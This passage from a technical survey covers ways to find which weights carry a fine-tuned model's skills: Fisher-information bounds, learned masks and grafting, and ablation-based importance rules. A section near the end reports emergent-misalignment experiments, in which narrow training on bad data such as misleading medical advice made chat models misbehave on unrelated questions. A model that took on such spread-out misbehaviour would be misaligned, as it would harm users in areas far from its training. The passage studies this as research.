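Write a = r − r̄ for the learning signal, which is how much better or worse an answer did than usual. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product: its size is at most the root-mean-square of one factor times the root-mean-square of the other. Since E[hᵢ²] is the diagonal Fisher Fᵢ, this gives

|gᵢ| ≤ √E[a²] × √Fᵢ

The first factor, the scale of the learning signal, is the same for every weight. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, this factor is at most one half, so no weight's expected gradient can exceed half the square root of its Fisher information. Because of the square root, a weight with 10,000 times less Fisher information has a limit only 100 times lower.

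The inequality works in one direction only. Suppose a model has four equally likely answers to a single prompt.

| Weight | h for the four answers | Fisher | Ceiling | Gradient if rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 | Gradient if rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | +0.01, +0.01, −0.01, −0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |

Weight B barely affects which answer the model gives, so no 0-or-1 reward can produce a large gradient for it. Weight A has a strong effect, but its gradient is large only if the answers it makes more likely are also the better ones. A weight that controls whether answers begin with "So" or "Therefore" could have very high Fisher information but no gradient when the reward depends only on correctness. Fisher information can therefore rule out weights that have little of it, at least for the next step, but it can't show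 which of the rest will have large gradients.

Zhang and colleagues prove the same inequality for supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation, with a different learning signal in each. In supervised fine-tuning, the signal a is the probability of an answer in the training data divided by its probability under the model, minus 1. If the data contain answers that the model would almost never write, a is very large and the ceiling is too high to be useful. The inequality is therefore most informative when the training text resembles the model's own, which is also when Mukherjee and colleagues found that the fewest weights changed.

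Weights with low Fisher information can still move during training, because the ceiling applies only to the expected gradient at a single step. Zhang and colleagues say that extending it to the total change over a run would mean accounting for gradient noise, the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule. Adam can move a weight with a tiny but steady gradient as far as one with a large gradient. Low Fisher information therefore explains small gradients better than it explains why few weights change.

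### Why most Fisher scores are low

A language model produces an answer one token at a time, and the Fisher information of a whole answer is the expected sum of a contribution from each token. Zhang and colleagues show that each contribution is a variance. Before choosing a token, the model gives every candidate a raw score, and changing weight i raises or lowers these scores. The token's contribution is the variance of those effects across the candidates, with each candidate counted in proportion to its probability. After "She drank a cup of", a weight that raises the scores of words for liquids might raise "tea" and "coffee" equally. Their relative probabilities would stay the same, so the weight would have low Fisher information there despite its large effect on both scores.

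To test this, they recomputed the variance in a 1.7-billion-weight model as if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely. With the model's real probabilities, the variance was 16% of that figure before training and 4% after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They conclude that likely tokens respond to weight changes in similar ways.

Confidence alone could produce much of the same effect. In the yes-or-no example, moving from p = 0.5 to p = 0.99 reduced the Fisher by a factor of 25, although the weight's effect on the two answers' raw scores did not change. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one token will have a small variance whether or not the likely candidates are alike. The comparison changes both how concentrated the probabilities are and which tokens receive them, so it can't separate the two explanations. Shuffling the model's probabilities among the tokens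 would help, because it would keep the concentration but remove any similarity.

### How well Fisher predicts the largest gradients

The ceiling allows high-Fisher weights to have large gradients but does not require it. Zhang and colleagues measured how often they do in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which they trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They estimated the diagonal Fisher from the model's own answers to 800 prompts and the gradient from eight answers to each of 300 other prompts. Following the definitions above, they averaged the squared contribution of each answer for the Fisher, and took the absolute value of the average contribution for the gradient.

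Before training, the top 1% of weights by Fisher information contained 47.4% of the top 1% by gradient, compared with 1% expected for a random set of the same size. This is a Jaccard overlap of 0.31, against 0.005 by chance. In on-policy distillation, which started from a different version of the model, the two top-1% sets shared 35.7% of their weights at the start and 47.9% after 20 steps.

Some of this agreement may come from noise in the gradient estimate. Even if a weight's true gradient is zero, its estimate from 2,400 answers will differ from zero by a random amount. That amount tends to be larger for weights with a high Fisher, because their gradients on individual answers are larger. High-Fisher weights would therefore be over-represented among the largest estimated gradients even if Fisher were unrelated to the true gradients. Using separate prompts to estimate the gradient and Fisher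 prevents the estimates from sharing sampling errors, but it doesn't remove this effect. Comparing the top 1% of weights from two independent gradient estimates would show how reliable the gradient ranking is.

This matters less for predicting what happens in training, because the gradients that moved the weights were even noisier. Each training step used only 32 answers. The Fisher ranking probably predicts where those gradients were largest, but that doesn't establish whether the large gradients were useful for mathematics.

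### Whether the ranking lasts through training

A mask chosen before training is of little use if the ranking of weights soon changes. Zhang and colleagues re-estimated the Fisher information during four full training runs and checked how many of the original top-scoring weights were still in the top set, at budgets from 0.05% to 5%.

| Training steps | Share of the original high-Fisher set still in the set | Share expected by chance |
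|---|---|---|
| 250 | 75.8–77.7% | 0.05–5% |
| 500 | 73.0–75.3% | 0.05–5% |
| 750 | 72.0–74.6% | 0.05–5% |
| 1,000 | 71.2–74.1% | 0.05–5% |

Nearly all the turnover appears in the first 250 steps. The model may have changed fastest then, but estimation error would produce the same pattern, because each ranking came from a fresh set of 800 answers and two such rankings would differ somewhat even for an unchanged model. If estimation error explains some of the turnover, the true ranking is more stable than it appears from these figures. Scoring the starting model twice, with different answers, would show how much turnover comes from estimation error alone.

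The low-Fisher weights also stayed low, with the average Fisher of the weights initially outside the high-Fisher set rising by only 15–17% over the 1,000 steps. This is consistent with the same study's finding that masks fixed before training kept most of the improvement from full training. By contrast, a fixed mask did poorly on the image classifier trained from scratch. The most likely reason for the difference is that pretraining had already settled which weights most influence the output.

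Even when the ranking is stable, weights outside the selected subset may also be able to learn the task. Zhang and colleagues state that the subset that supports learning need not be unique, and the inequality is consistent with this. It limits each weight's gradient separately, so many weights with modest Fisher scores could together provide as much improvement as a few with high scores.

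## Learning a binary mask

Movement and Fisher rules score weights one at a time. Learned-mask methods instead build a grafted model, measure its loss on the task and adjust the whole mask to reduce that loss. Gradient descent can't adjust a mask directly, because it makes small changes and a mask entry can only be zero or one.

### From a score to a yes-or-no choice

The usual solution is to give each weight a score sᵢ, which can be any real number, and pass it through the sigmoid function:

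σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

This rises smoothly from near 0 for very negative scores to near 1 for very positive ones, with σ(0) = 0.5. During the search, σ(sᵢ) takes the place of the mask entry, so the model is

θ⁰ + σ(s) ⊙ Δ

and a weight with σ(sᵢ) = 0.3 receives 30% of its update. The pretrained weights and the updates usually stay fixed while training changes the scores. By the chain rule, the gradient for a score is

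∂L/∂sᵢ = gᵢ × Δᵢ × σ(sᵢ)(1 − σ(sᵢ))

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss for weight i in the partly grafted model.

The product gᵢΔᵢ combines movement with gradient. A weight that did not move has Δᵢ = 0, so its score never changes. If a weight moved by +0.01 and its gradient is −2, adding more of the update lowers the loss, so gradient descent raises the score; if the gradient is +2, the score falls. Movement and Fisher rules ignore the sign of this product, which may partly explain why Panigrahi and colleagues found that learned masks share few weights with Fisher masks. The gradient gᵢ also depends on the rest of the mask, so if two weights have the same effect, raising one score can remove the reason to raise the other.

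At the end of the search, a hard cut-off sets mᵢ = 1 where σ(sᵢ) is above 0.5 and mᵢ = 0 elsewhere. This can hurt the model's performance if many values of σ(sᵢ) are still far from both 0 and 1. For example, a thousand weights with σ(sᵢ) = 0.4 each contribute 40% of their updates during the search and nothing after the cut-off.

Several techniques reduce this problem by pushing entries towards 0 or 1 during training. *NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023), a software toolkit for finding subnetworks, includes two of them. Continuous sparsification gradually turns a soft mask into a hard one, typically by dividing the scores by a temperature that falls during training. If the temperature falls from 50 to 0.1, the mask entry for a score of 1 rises from 0.505 to 0.99995. Hard-concrete masking adds random noise to the scores, stretches the sigmoid's output to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and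 clips it to the range from 0 to 1. A sigmoid output of 0.05 then becomes exactly 0, and one of 0.95 becomes exactly 1. Another option, the straight-through estimator, runs the model with a binary mask but ignores the cut-off when computing gradients.

The search must also limit the mask's size, since a mask of all ones reproduces the fine-tuned model. Researchers may penalise the sum of the mask entries, stop the search early or cap the number of selected weights, and this choice can affect which weights the search selects.

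### The 2023 search on RoBERTa

The best-known example is now a historical one. In 2023, Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT that is tiny by current standards, on 13 text-classification tasks. They used SGD, kept the word embeddings fixed, and trained on either 64 or 4,096 examples per class. Their search for a mask with a 0.01% budget worked as follows:

1. Start with the 0.001% of weights that moved furthest.
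2. Give every weight a score for switching. A weight in the starting mask has the entry 1 − σ(sᵢ), and a weight outside it has σ(sᵢ). All scores begin very low, so nothing has switched yet.
3. Take 100 steps of SGD on the task loss, with a learning rate of 10 million.
4. Graft the resulting mask, which contains fewer than 8,500 weights.

Small gradients help explain the huge learning rate. When σ(sᵢ) is near 0, the factor σ(sᵢ)(1 − σ(sᵢ)) is also near 0, and the updates Δᵢ are small too, so the scores receive minute gradients. With so few steps, the search probably switches mainly the weights for which gᵢΔᵢ is large near the starting mask, so it searches the possible combinations less fully than the optimisation problem suggests.

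The table shows four of the tasks with 4,096 examples per class. The random graft changes only one weight in 10,000, so its score reasonably approximates the pretrained model's. The last column estimates how much of fine-tuning's improvement the learned graft recovered, using the random graft's score as the baseline.

| Task | Random graft | Learned graft | Fine-tuned model | Accuracy kept | Improvement recovered |
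|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 77.8 | 92.4 | 92.3 | 100% | 101% |
| AG News (news topics) | 65.8 | 91.1 | 92.7 | 98% | 94% |
| QNLI (whether a passage answers a question) | 50.7 | 84.7 | 88.0 | 96% | 91% |
| QQP (whether two questions are duplicates) | 51.6 | 76.3 | 79.6 | 96% | 88% |

The QQP figures are F1 scores, which penalize both missed and false duplicates. On all 12 tasks with results at this data size, the graft kept more than 95% of the fine-tuned score. The average loss was 0.7 points on tasks with one sentence and 3.4 points on tasks that compare two. With 64 examples per class, the graft kept 93–94% on three of the 13 tasks and at least 95% on the rest.

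When the masks kept few updates, the learned ones also did much better than masks of the same size made from the weights that moved most. Movement alone was therefore a poor guide to which few thousand updates would work together. But the learned masks had the advantage of being chosen with labelled examples of the task, which the movement rule did not use.

Larger masks narrowed the remaining gap slowly. On QNLI, the graft scored 84.7 with 0.01% of the weights, 86.0 with 0.1% and 86.5 with 1%, compared with 88.0 for the full update. Making the mask 100 times larger recovered just over half of the missing 3.3 points. The rest of the improvement may depend on many small updates, or the 100-step search may be bad at finding the right weights.

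### How the graft differs from the fine-tuned model

The graft and the fine-tuned model can have similar accuracy but give different answers. On SST-2, their accuracies differed by only 0.1 points, but they disagreed on about 5% of the test sentences. On QNLI, they disagreed on 11%.

The graft was also less overconfident than the fine-tuned model. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On QNLI, it was 10.2 points for the fine-tuned model and 1.0 for the graft. The QNLI graft also did better on unfamiliar data, scoring 80.1% on SNLI, a related task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, while the fine-tuned model scored 62.1%. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that the graft captures a purer form of the skill, without details specific to the training set.

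Two of their other results complicate this explanation. They also moved every weight part of the way from its pretrained to its fine-tuned value, without a mask. In a comparison of transfer between tasks like these, the best such mixture scored 79.6% on the unfamiliar data, almost the same as the best graft's 80.0%. The mixture did worse on the original task, at 80.5% against 84.2%, so the mask did help there. But much of the benefit on unfamiliar data may come from applying less of the update, whichever weights receive it.

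Masked retraining with the QNLI mask raised accuracy on QNLI from 84.7% to 87.4% but lowered accuracy on SNLI from 80.1% to 66.4%. The selected weights were the same both times, so the higher SNLI accuracy must have depended on their values from the full run. Knowing which weights a mask contains is therefore not enough to predict how the resulting model will behave outside its training task.

The search also depended on the optimiser used in fine-tuning. For single-task models trained with AdamW, Panigrahi and colleagues could find a sparse graft that performed well on SST-2 or QNLI only after adding a small penalty on the total movement, Σ|Δᵢ|, during fine-tuning. This fits with Adam's tendency to move many weights by similar amounts. However, the penalty produces a different fine-tuned model because it trains the model to concentrate its changes. A concentrated solution therefore exists,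 but ordinary AdamW training had not reached one that this search could find.

### How search settings affect the mask

Starting the search from the weights that moved most affects which mask it finds, as well as how quickly. In another experiment, Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned one model on eight tasks together and searched for a separate mask for each task. Because the tasks shared a single update, the weights that moved most were the same for all of them. Searches that started from an empty mask produced masks with little overlap. The masks overlapped more when the searches started from the top 0.001% of weights by movement, and more still with the top 0.01%.

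If two masks of 8,500 weights both keep the same 850 starting weights, they overlap by at least 10%, even if the searches select no other weights in common. A reader might take that overlap as evidence of a shared skill when it partly comes from the starting mask.

He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Localize-and-Stitch*, removed the movement-based start. They wanted to merge several fine-tuned models into one, which works better if each model's essential updates are few and in different places. Their search minimises

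L(θ⁰ + σ(s) ⊙ Δ) + λ Σᵢ σ(sᵢ)

and rounds the entries at the end. A larger λ gives a smaller mask, so the penalty does the job that early stopping did in the 2023 search. On RoBERTa-base, 1% of the weights recovered over 99% of the fine-tuned performance. This is a higher standard than 95%, but the mask is also 100 times larger.

The two searches found the important updates in somewhat different places. Panigrahi et al. report that most of their selected weights were in the attention value matrices, the first layer of each multilayer perceptron and the normalisation layers. For most tasks, the middle layers contained the largest share. He et al. report that their selected weights were mostly in the normalisation layers, at depths that varied by task.

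That description can't be a literal count. RoBERTa-base has only about 38,000 normalisation weights, and a 1% mask contains roughly a million weights, so they can make up only a few per cent of it. The search must have selected an unusually high proportion of the normalisation weights, but most of the mask was made up of other weights. Both searches favoured normalisation layers, but their budgets, starting points and penalties all differed, so we can't tell which of these caused the other differences.

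The quality of the mask depends partly on how much task data the search uses. He et al. normally used 64 examples per class, but found that even eight gave better merged models than selecting weights by movement. More examples improved the results further.

The budget also depends on the amount of data used in fine-tuning. When Panigrahi and colleagues raised the training set from 4,096 to as many as 50,000 examples per class, they increased the budget to 0.03% of the weights and trained the mask for ten times as many passes through the data. On QNLI, the graft scored 88.9 and the fine-tuned model 91.8. Quadrupling the mask to 0.12% raised the graft's score only to 89.6. For GPT-2, a small text-generating model, they used 0.05% of the weights and kept at least 93% of the score on every task. A figure such as 0.01% is therefore specific to a particular combination of model, training set and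 search, rather than a general measurement of how much space a skill needs.

He et al. also tried the larger GPT2-XL, but the results are weak evidence about learned skills. They merged the selected updates from three models and tested the merged model on several benchmarks, including MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions. It scored 24.7% on MMLU, while the fine-tuned model it was meant to match scored 27.3%. Guessing gives about 25%, so a model with none of the skill could still keep 90% of the fine-tuned model's score.

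### Larger masks in chat models

Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, learned masks over the updates of four chat models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. They gave one score to each row and each column of a matrix instead of one to each weight. A weight keeps its update only if both its row and its column are on. They used hard zero-or-one entries with the straight-through estimator, and looked for the smallest mask that kept the task loss below a chosen limit:

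minimise Σᵢ σ(sᵢ), subject to task loss ≤ ε

The pressure to shrink the mask increases while the loss is below the limit and decreases when the loss exceeds it. The researcher therefore sets the performance requirement explicitly, whereas with a fixed penalty they find out only afterwards how much performance the mask lost.

The resulting masks kept a much larger share of the entries than the ones for RoBERTa. They kept 22–62% for models trained to give one fixed reply to everything, 16–41% for refusing harmful requests, and 45–70% for writing in a Shakespearean style. The masked style models also lost much of the style. On a five-point scale of how Shakespearean the writing was, the fine-tuned models scored 0.79–1.75 and the masked models 0.26–1.18.

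Lin and colleagues continued to train the updates while they learned the mask, so these are not pure grafts. Doing both switched off 2.4 to 2.9 times as much of the mask as learning the mask alone over the original updates. The remaining weights can evidently learn to make up for those that are removed, so the final mask shows where training can put a behaviour, which may not be where the original fine-tuning run put it.

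Lin and colleagues interpret the larger style masks as a sign that style is spread more widely through the model. That is plausible, but the search stopped when the mask no longer shrank or performance had fallen too far. The size one optimiser reached is only an upper limit on how small a working mask could be.

### One ranking for every budget

The methods so far produce a mask of one size, so comparing ten budgets can mean running ten searches. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn a single ranking that gives a mask at any budget. The name refers to Russian nesting dolls, because each mask contains all the smaller ones. They developed the method for a model's internal activations and then applied it to weight updates. For N units, which might be weights or rows, the weight version has these steps:

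1. Set every score to zero.
2. Choose a budget k at random between 1 and N − 1.
3. Find the number c for which the values σ(sᵢ + c) add up to k, and use these values as the mask.
4. Run the partly grafted model, compute the loss, and adjust the scores by gradient descent.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a new budget. At the end, sort the scores and select the top k for whatever budget is wanted.

Suppose three units have scores of 2, 0 and −2. With a budget of 1, their mask entries are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With a budget of 2, they are about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every entry rises with the budget, but the order stays the same. Because each step uses a different budget, the scores have to work reasonably well for both small and large masks, and the method needs no separate penalty on size.

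A single ranking can't always give the best mask at every budget. Suppose two updates help only as a pair, while a third gives a small benefit alone. The best mask of size 1 contains the third update, but the best mask of size 2 may be the pair. This conflict seems uncommon in the cases Arora and colleagues tested. They used two other methods to train separate masks of different sizes. On average, the larger mask included 97% of the smaller mask's contents with one method and 90% with the other. Those masks selected large components such as attention heads, so individual weights could behave differently.

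### The link with gradient rankings

At the first step all scores are zero, so every mask entry has the same value, t = k/N. The partly grafted model is θ⁰ + tΔ, a point on the straight line between the pretrained and fine-tuned models. Write aᵢ(t) = gᵢΔᵢ for the gradient of weight i at that point times its update. This product estimates how the loss would change if the weight received all of its update, assuming that its gradient stayed constant. The gradient for the score is

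∂L/∂sᵢ = t(1 − t) × (aᵢ(t) − ā(t))

where ā(t) is the average over all the weights. Subtracting the average reflects the fixed budget, since giving one weight a larger share of the mask must reduce the share of the others.

Now average over the random budgets. With plain SGD, a learning rate η and many weights, the expected first change in the score is close to

−(η/6) × (Aᵢ − Ā), where Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ 6t(1 − t) aᵢ(t) dt

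and Ā is the average of all the Aᵢ. This is a version of integrated gradients, which adds up gradient-times-change along a path between two states. The standard version gives every point on the path equal weight, while the factor 6t(1 − t) gives more weight to the middle. Arora and colleagues prove this result for activations, and the same algebra applies when the mask mixes two sets of weights.

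If the search stopped after one small step, it would rank weights by their gradients, but unlike a Fisher score or an absolute gradient, the ranking would also include each weight's update and keep the sign. After that step, the scores are no longer equal, so later gradients come from models that contain more of some updates than others. This lets the ranking respond to how the selected updates combine.

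Those later steps can matter a great deal. On a benchmark for ranking the attention heads and multilayer perceptrons that produce a model's answers, a random ranking scores about 0.25, and integrated gradients averaged 1.29. Matryoshka Attribution averaged 2.06 after the usual 500 steps and 2.30 after 5,000. Its ranking was evidently still improving after 500 steps, so the number of steps affects this method too.

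The ranking also depends on the distribution of budgets and on the optimiser. Choosing small budgets more often improved the smallest masks but gave worse results overall. When the constant ε in Adam's update rule is very small, the first step changes every score by the same amount, and the gradient determines only the direction. On a task that ranked individual neurons, a larger ε of 0.01 worked better, probably because it let the sizes of the gradients influence the ranking.

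### Narrow training and its wider effects

Arora and colleagues have also used a version that learns from rewards to study which weight changes affect refusals in chat models. Their experiments on emergent misalignment are more relevant to what a mask has to match. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as misleading medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions.

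They fine-tuned several chat models on data of this kind and on harmless equivalents. In one experiment, the models learned to answer French questions in German and were tested on whether they also answered English questions in German. Others involved pirate speech, British spelling and writing in capitals. They then ranked the rows of the weight matrices by how much each row's update reduced the training loss.

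Grafting less than 1% of the units was enough to restore the trained behaviour, and grafting the top 0.1% recovered nearly all of the improvement in loss on new examples of the training task. The 0.1% graft recovered less of the improvement on the training examples, which suggests that some of the remaining updates served to memorise those examples.

These models were fine-tuned with AdamW, without the movement penalty that was necessary for RoBERTa, so AdamW does not always rule out small grafts. But these experiments also differed from the RoBERTa ones in using LoRA adapters, far larger models, and a mask that selected whole rows at ten times the budget.

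| Search | What it selects | What limits the size | Updates also trained? | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panigrahi and colleagues, RoBERTa | Single weights | Small starting mask, few steps | No | 0.01% |
| He and colleagues | Single weights | Penalty on the sum of entries | No | 1% |
| Lin and colleagues | Rows and columns | Penalty, with a limit on the loss | Yes | 16–70% |
| Arora and colleagues, narrow fine-tuning | Rows | Random budget at each step | No | 0.1% |

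Each size in the table goes with a different performance test, so the table does not rank the methods. A percentage means little unless the reader knows which search produced it. Lin et al. and Arora et al. both scored groups of weights instead of single weights, yet the sizes they report differ by a factor of more than 100.

The wider effects usually needed more of the update than the trained behaviour did. For some datasets, a mask of under 0.1% kept the trained behaviour and removed nearly all of its spread to other prompts. For others, such as medical advice in the 14-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model, the trained behaviour and its spread appeared together as the mask grew. A small mask can therefore match the fine-tuned model on its training task and still miss one of the most important changes in its behaviour.

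This does not show that the wider effects are in different weights. The search minimised the loss on the training task, so it did not select for updates that affected behaviour elsewhere. A second search for a mask that reproduces the fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated questions might find one just as small.

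## Selecting weights by the damage their removal does

A mask search looks for updates that produce a skill when added to the pretrained model. Damage rules start from the finished model, take something out and measure how much worse the model gets. The ablation importance of a set of weights S is the resulting rise in loss:

I(S) = L(model without S) − L(full model)

The resulting ranking depends on what replaces the removed weights, how many of them go at once, and which loss the researcher measures.

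### What replaces the removed weights

If removal means reverting a weight to its pretrained value, a weight that fine-tuning never changed has an importance of exactly zero, even though zeroing it may wreck the model. Most studies of removal examine a single finished model with no pretrained version to revert to, so they use zeroing or a similar substitution. Many of them replace activations (the numbers that units inside the network output for a given input) rather than weights. Setting a whole row's weights and bias to zero is equivalent to replacing its output with zero, because the row then outputs zero for every input.

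Setting a unit's output to zero can do more than remove information. Suppose the output is always close to 2.5. It carries no information about the input, but training has adjusted the later layers to receive about 2.5, so replacing it with 0 may disrupt them. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the disruption "spoofing". To reduce spoofing, a researcher can substitute the unit's average output, its output on a random other input (resampling), or its output on a nearly identical input without the relevant information (a counterfactual). Li and Janson propose searching for the constant that does the least damage.

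They compared these options on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, using sentences where the model must predict which of two people received an object. The counterfactual inputs had different names.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual importance | Damage from the best constant, as a share of this damage (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Average output | 0.825 | 33.0% |
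| Output on a random input | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Best constant | 0.907 | 100% |

Replacing a component with the best constant removes as much information as replacing it with zero, so the extra damage from zeroing must come from spoofing. For a typical component, spoofing accounted for about nine-tenths of the total damage from zeroing.

GPT-2 may be an unusually bad case for zeroing. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zeroing units' outputs with replacing them with their averages on tests of grammar. The performance drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988–0.999 in five models, including Llama and Mistral, but only at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The average output was near zero in the five models but often not in GPT-2. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar results for the two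 methods in an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Zeroing five attention heads lowered performance on school mathematics by 40.6, and using their average outputs lowered it by 36.3.

The same reasoning applies to replacing weights directly. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), replacing weights with the average of their whole matrix, which is close to zero, changed the model's output probabilities almost exactly as much as zeroing them did. The size of the change typically differed from that of zeroing by about 2%, compared with about 55% when column averages were used.

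### When zeroing and resampling disagree

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), two ways of removing the same neurons lead to opposite conclusions about them. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, mainly by how much zeroing them reduced the margin on ten two-option questions about capital cities. The margin is the correct option's score minus the other option's. Zeroing all 12 neurons reduced it by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' outputs with their values from other capital questions changed the margin by 1% at most.

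The neurons' outputs hardly varied between questions. Their typical size was 2.53, and they typically differed from their average by only 0.12. Zeroing them therefore removed a steady signal that the answer depended on, with no sign that it removed information about Paris or any other city. On ten new questions, zeroing the same neurons reduced the margin by 24%.

This is a pilot study of one small model and 20 questions, with one random group per question. It changed activations only at the last token of the prompt and did not change any weights. The substitute values all came from questions in the same format, and resampling can't detect a contribution that is the same for every question, so the neurons may still be essential for answering two-option questions.

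The disagreement also did not appear in Yavuz's second experiment, which used two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. In Qwen3-1.7B, zeroing 12 neurons reduced the margin by 131%, and resampling them reduced it by 137%. Either reduction was enough to make the model rank the wrong answer above the right one.

### One weight or a whole group

If two weights supply the same signal, removing either one may do no harm, although removing both would do severe damage. A ranking based on single removals would put both near the bottom. Other components may also compensate for a missing one, which is a known confound in removal tests.

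Replacing a unit's output with a value from another input can give a different result from removing the unit. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in an idealised model, every single-unit replacement can change a decision that no single-unit removal changes. For example, suppose two units each contribute −0.5 to a score, and the model answers "no" when the total is negative. Removing either unit leaves −0.5, so the answer stays "no". Replacing one unit's −0.5 with +1 gives +0.5, so the answer becomes "yes".

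Even exact single-removal scores can therefore select a poor group. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model responsible for a task, measures how far the selected connections alone are from reproducing the full model's behaviour, where 0 is perfect. On the task with two people, exact scores gave the best result in GPT-2 small, 0.02. In Qwen2.5-0.5B they gave 0.49, compared with 0.72 for a random selection and 0.01–0.02 for approximations based on integrated gradients. The poor result in Qwen may be partly because exact scoring was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples.

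The result also depends on the size of the parts removed. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) selected parts of five language models for each of six tasks, then removed them. With attention heads and whole multilayer perceptrons, removing a task's own selection reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing the selections for other tasks. With a second scoring method, the difference was 5.4 points. With individual neurons, removing a task's own selection did far more damage than removing those for other tasks. A researcher who tested only large components could easily conclude that the models had no task-specific parts.

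### Which loss the removal raises

A researcher can measure loss against the correct labels or, as Li and Janson do, against the full model's own predictions. Importance can be negative only when loss is measured against labels, because removing a weight that causes mistakes makes the model better. The full model already matches its own predictions, so removing a weight can't bring it closer to them.

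This choice also determines which of the simpler rules a damage ranking resembles. Reverting one weight changes it by −Δᵢ. If the change is small and the loss uses labels, the importance is about

−gᵢΔᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient in the fine-tuned model. This is the same product that drives a learned mask, with the sign reversed. If the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the full model's output probabilities, there is no first-order term, and the importance is about

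½FᵢΔᵢ²

where Fᵢ is the weight's diagonal Fisher information in the fine-tuned model. To score highly, a weight must have moved and the output must be sensitive to it. For zeroing, the fine-tuned value θᵢ¹ takes the place of Δᵢ in both formulas, so large weights can score highly even if fine-tuning never moved them.

The examples used to measure the loss also matter. Measuring loss on ordinary text identifies weights that the model needs for almost everything, including the skill in question. Finding weights specific to a skill requires a comparison, such as the loss on examples that need the skill minus the loss on similar examples that don't.

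### Approximating millions of removals

Exact scoring requires running the altered model on test examples after each removal. If each test took one second, testing the 1.4 million rows of an 8-billion-weight Llama model would take 16 days. Testing its weights individually would take about 250 years, not counting tests of pairs.

The approximation that needs the least computation computes the gradient once and multiplies each weight's gradient by the change that removal would make to the weight. For zeroing, this gives −θᵢgᵢ. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) used this score to choose weights in three models with 3 to 12 billion weights. In a Llama model, zeroing about 1,500 weights chosen this way, or one in two million, reduced scores to nearly zero on most of the tests. Zeroing the same number chosen by size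 or gradient alone did much less harm.

The same experiments show that the score can identify important weights but get the direction of their effect wrong. A strongly negative score predicts that zeroing the weight will lower the loss, but removing the weights with the most negative scores also made the models collapse. The score relies on a gradient, which approximates the effect of only very small changes, so it can be wrong about zeroing a large weight.

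Gradient estimates for activations have similar problems, and their accuracy varies greatly between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared these estimates with exact replacement in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. The correlation was 0.946 in one model and at most about 0.1 in the other.

Two methods try to correct this. Integrated gradients uses gradients from several points between the removed state and the actual one. Relevance propagation starts from the model's output score and works back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share of the score among its inputs according to how much they contributed. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested a version of relevance propagation on the outputs of the multilayer perceptrons in GPT-2 Large. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the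 effects of exact replacement, compared with 0.006 for the plain gradient.

Either approximation can work well, but the two often disagree. Li and Subramani found an average rank correlation of only 0.36 between the two methods' scores for the same example. The components the two methods selected for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while those that integrated gradients selected for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. The choice of approximation therefore affected the selection more than the choice of task did.

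### An audit of seven rules

Eswar and colleagues tested rules like these by zeroing the whole rows of weight matrices that the rules selected in finished models. They did not test fine-tuning updates, so their audit can show whether a rule finds important rows, but not whether those rows hold what the model learned during fine-tuning.

They applied seven rules to five models with 1 to 12 billion weights, using 128 short samples of Wikipedia text for the rules that need data. Each rule ranked all the rows in a model together. They then zeroed the lowest-ranked 30% in one copy of the model and the highest-ranked 30% in another, with no retraining. Under a good rule, the zeroing should do little harm to the first copy and a lot to the second.

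The measure of harm was perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A model that always gave 100 tokens an equal chance would have a perplexity of 100. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which started with a perplexity of 10.6. The second column compares each rule's ranking from 8 samples with its ranking from all 128.

| Rule and what it scores | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 samples | Perplexity, lowest 30% zeroed | Perplexity, highest 30% zeroed |
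|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 762,000 | 645,000 |
| Magnitude: average weight size | No data needed | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 |
| Wanda: weight sizes times typical input sizes | 0.9998 | 360,000 | 976,000 |
| Mean activation: average output size | 0.994 | 140,000 | 931,000 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1,400,000 |
| Consensus: average rank from the two rules above | 0.945 | 66 | 1,540,000 |

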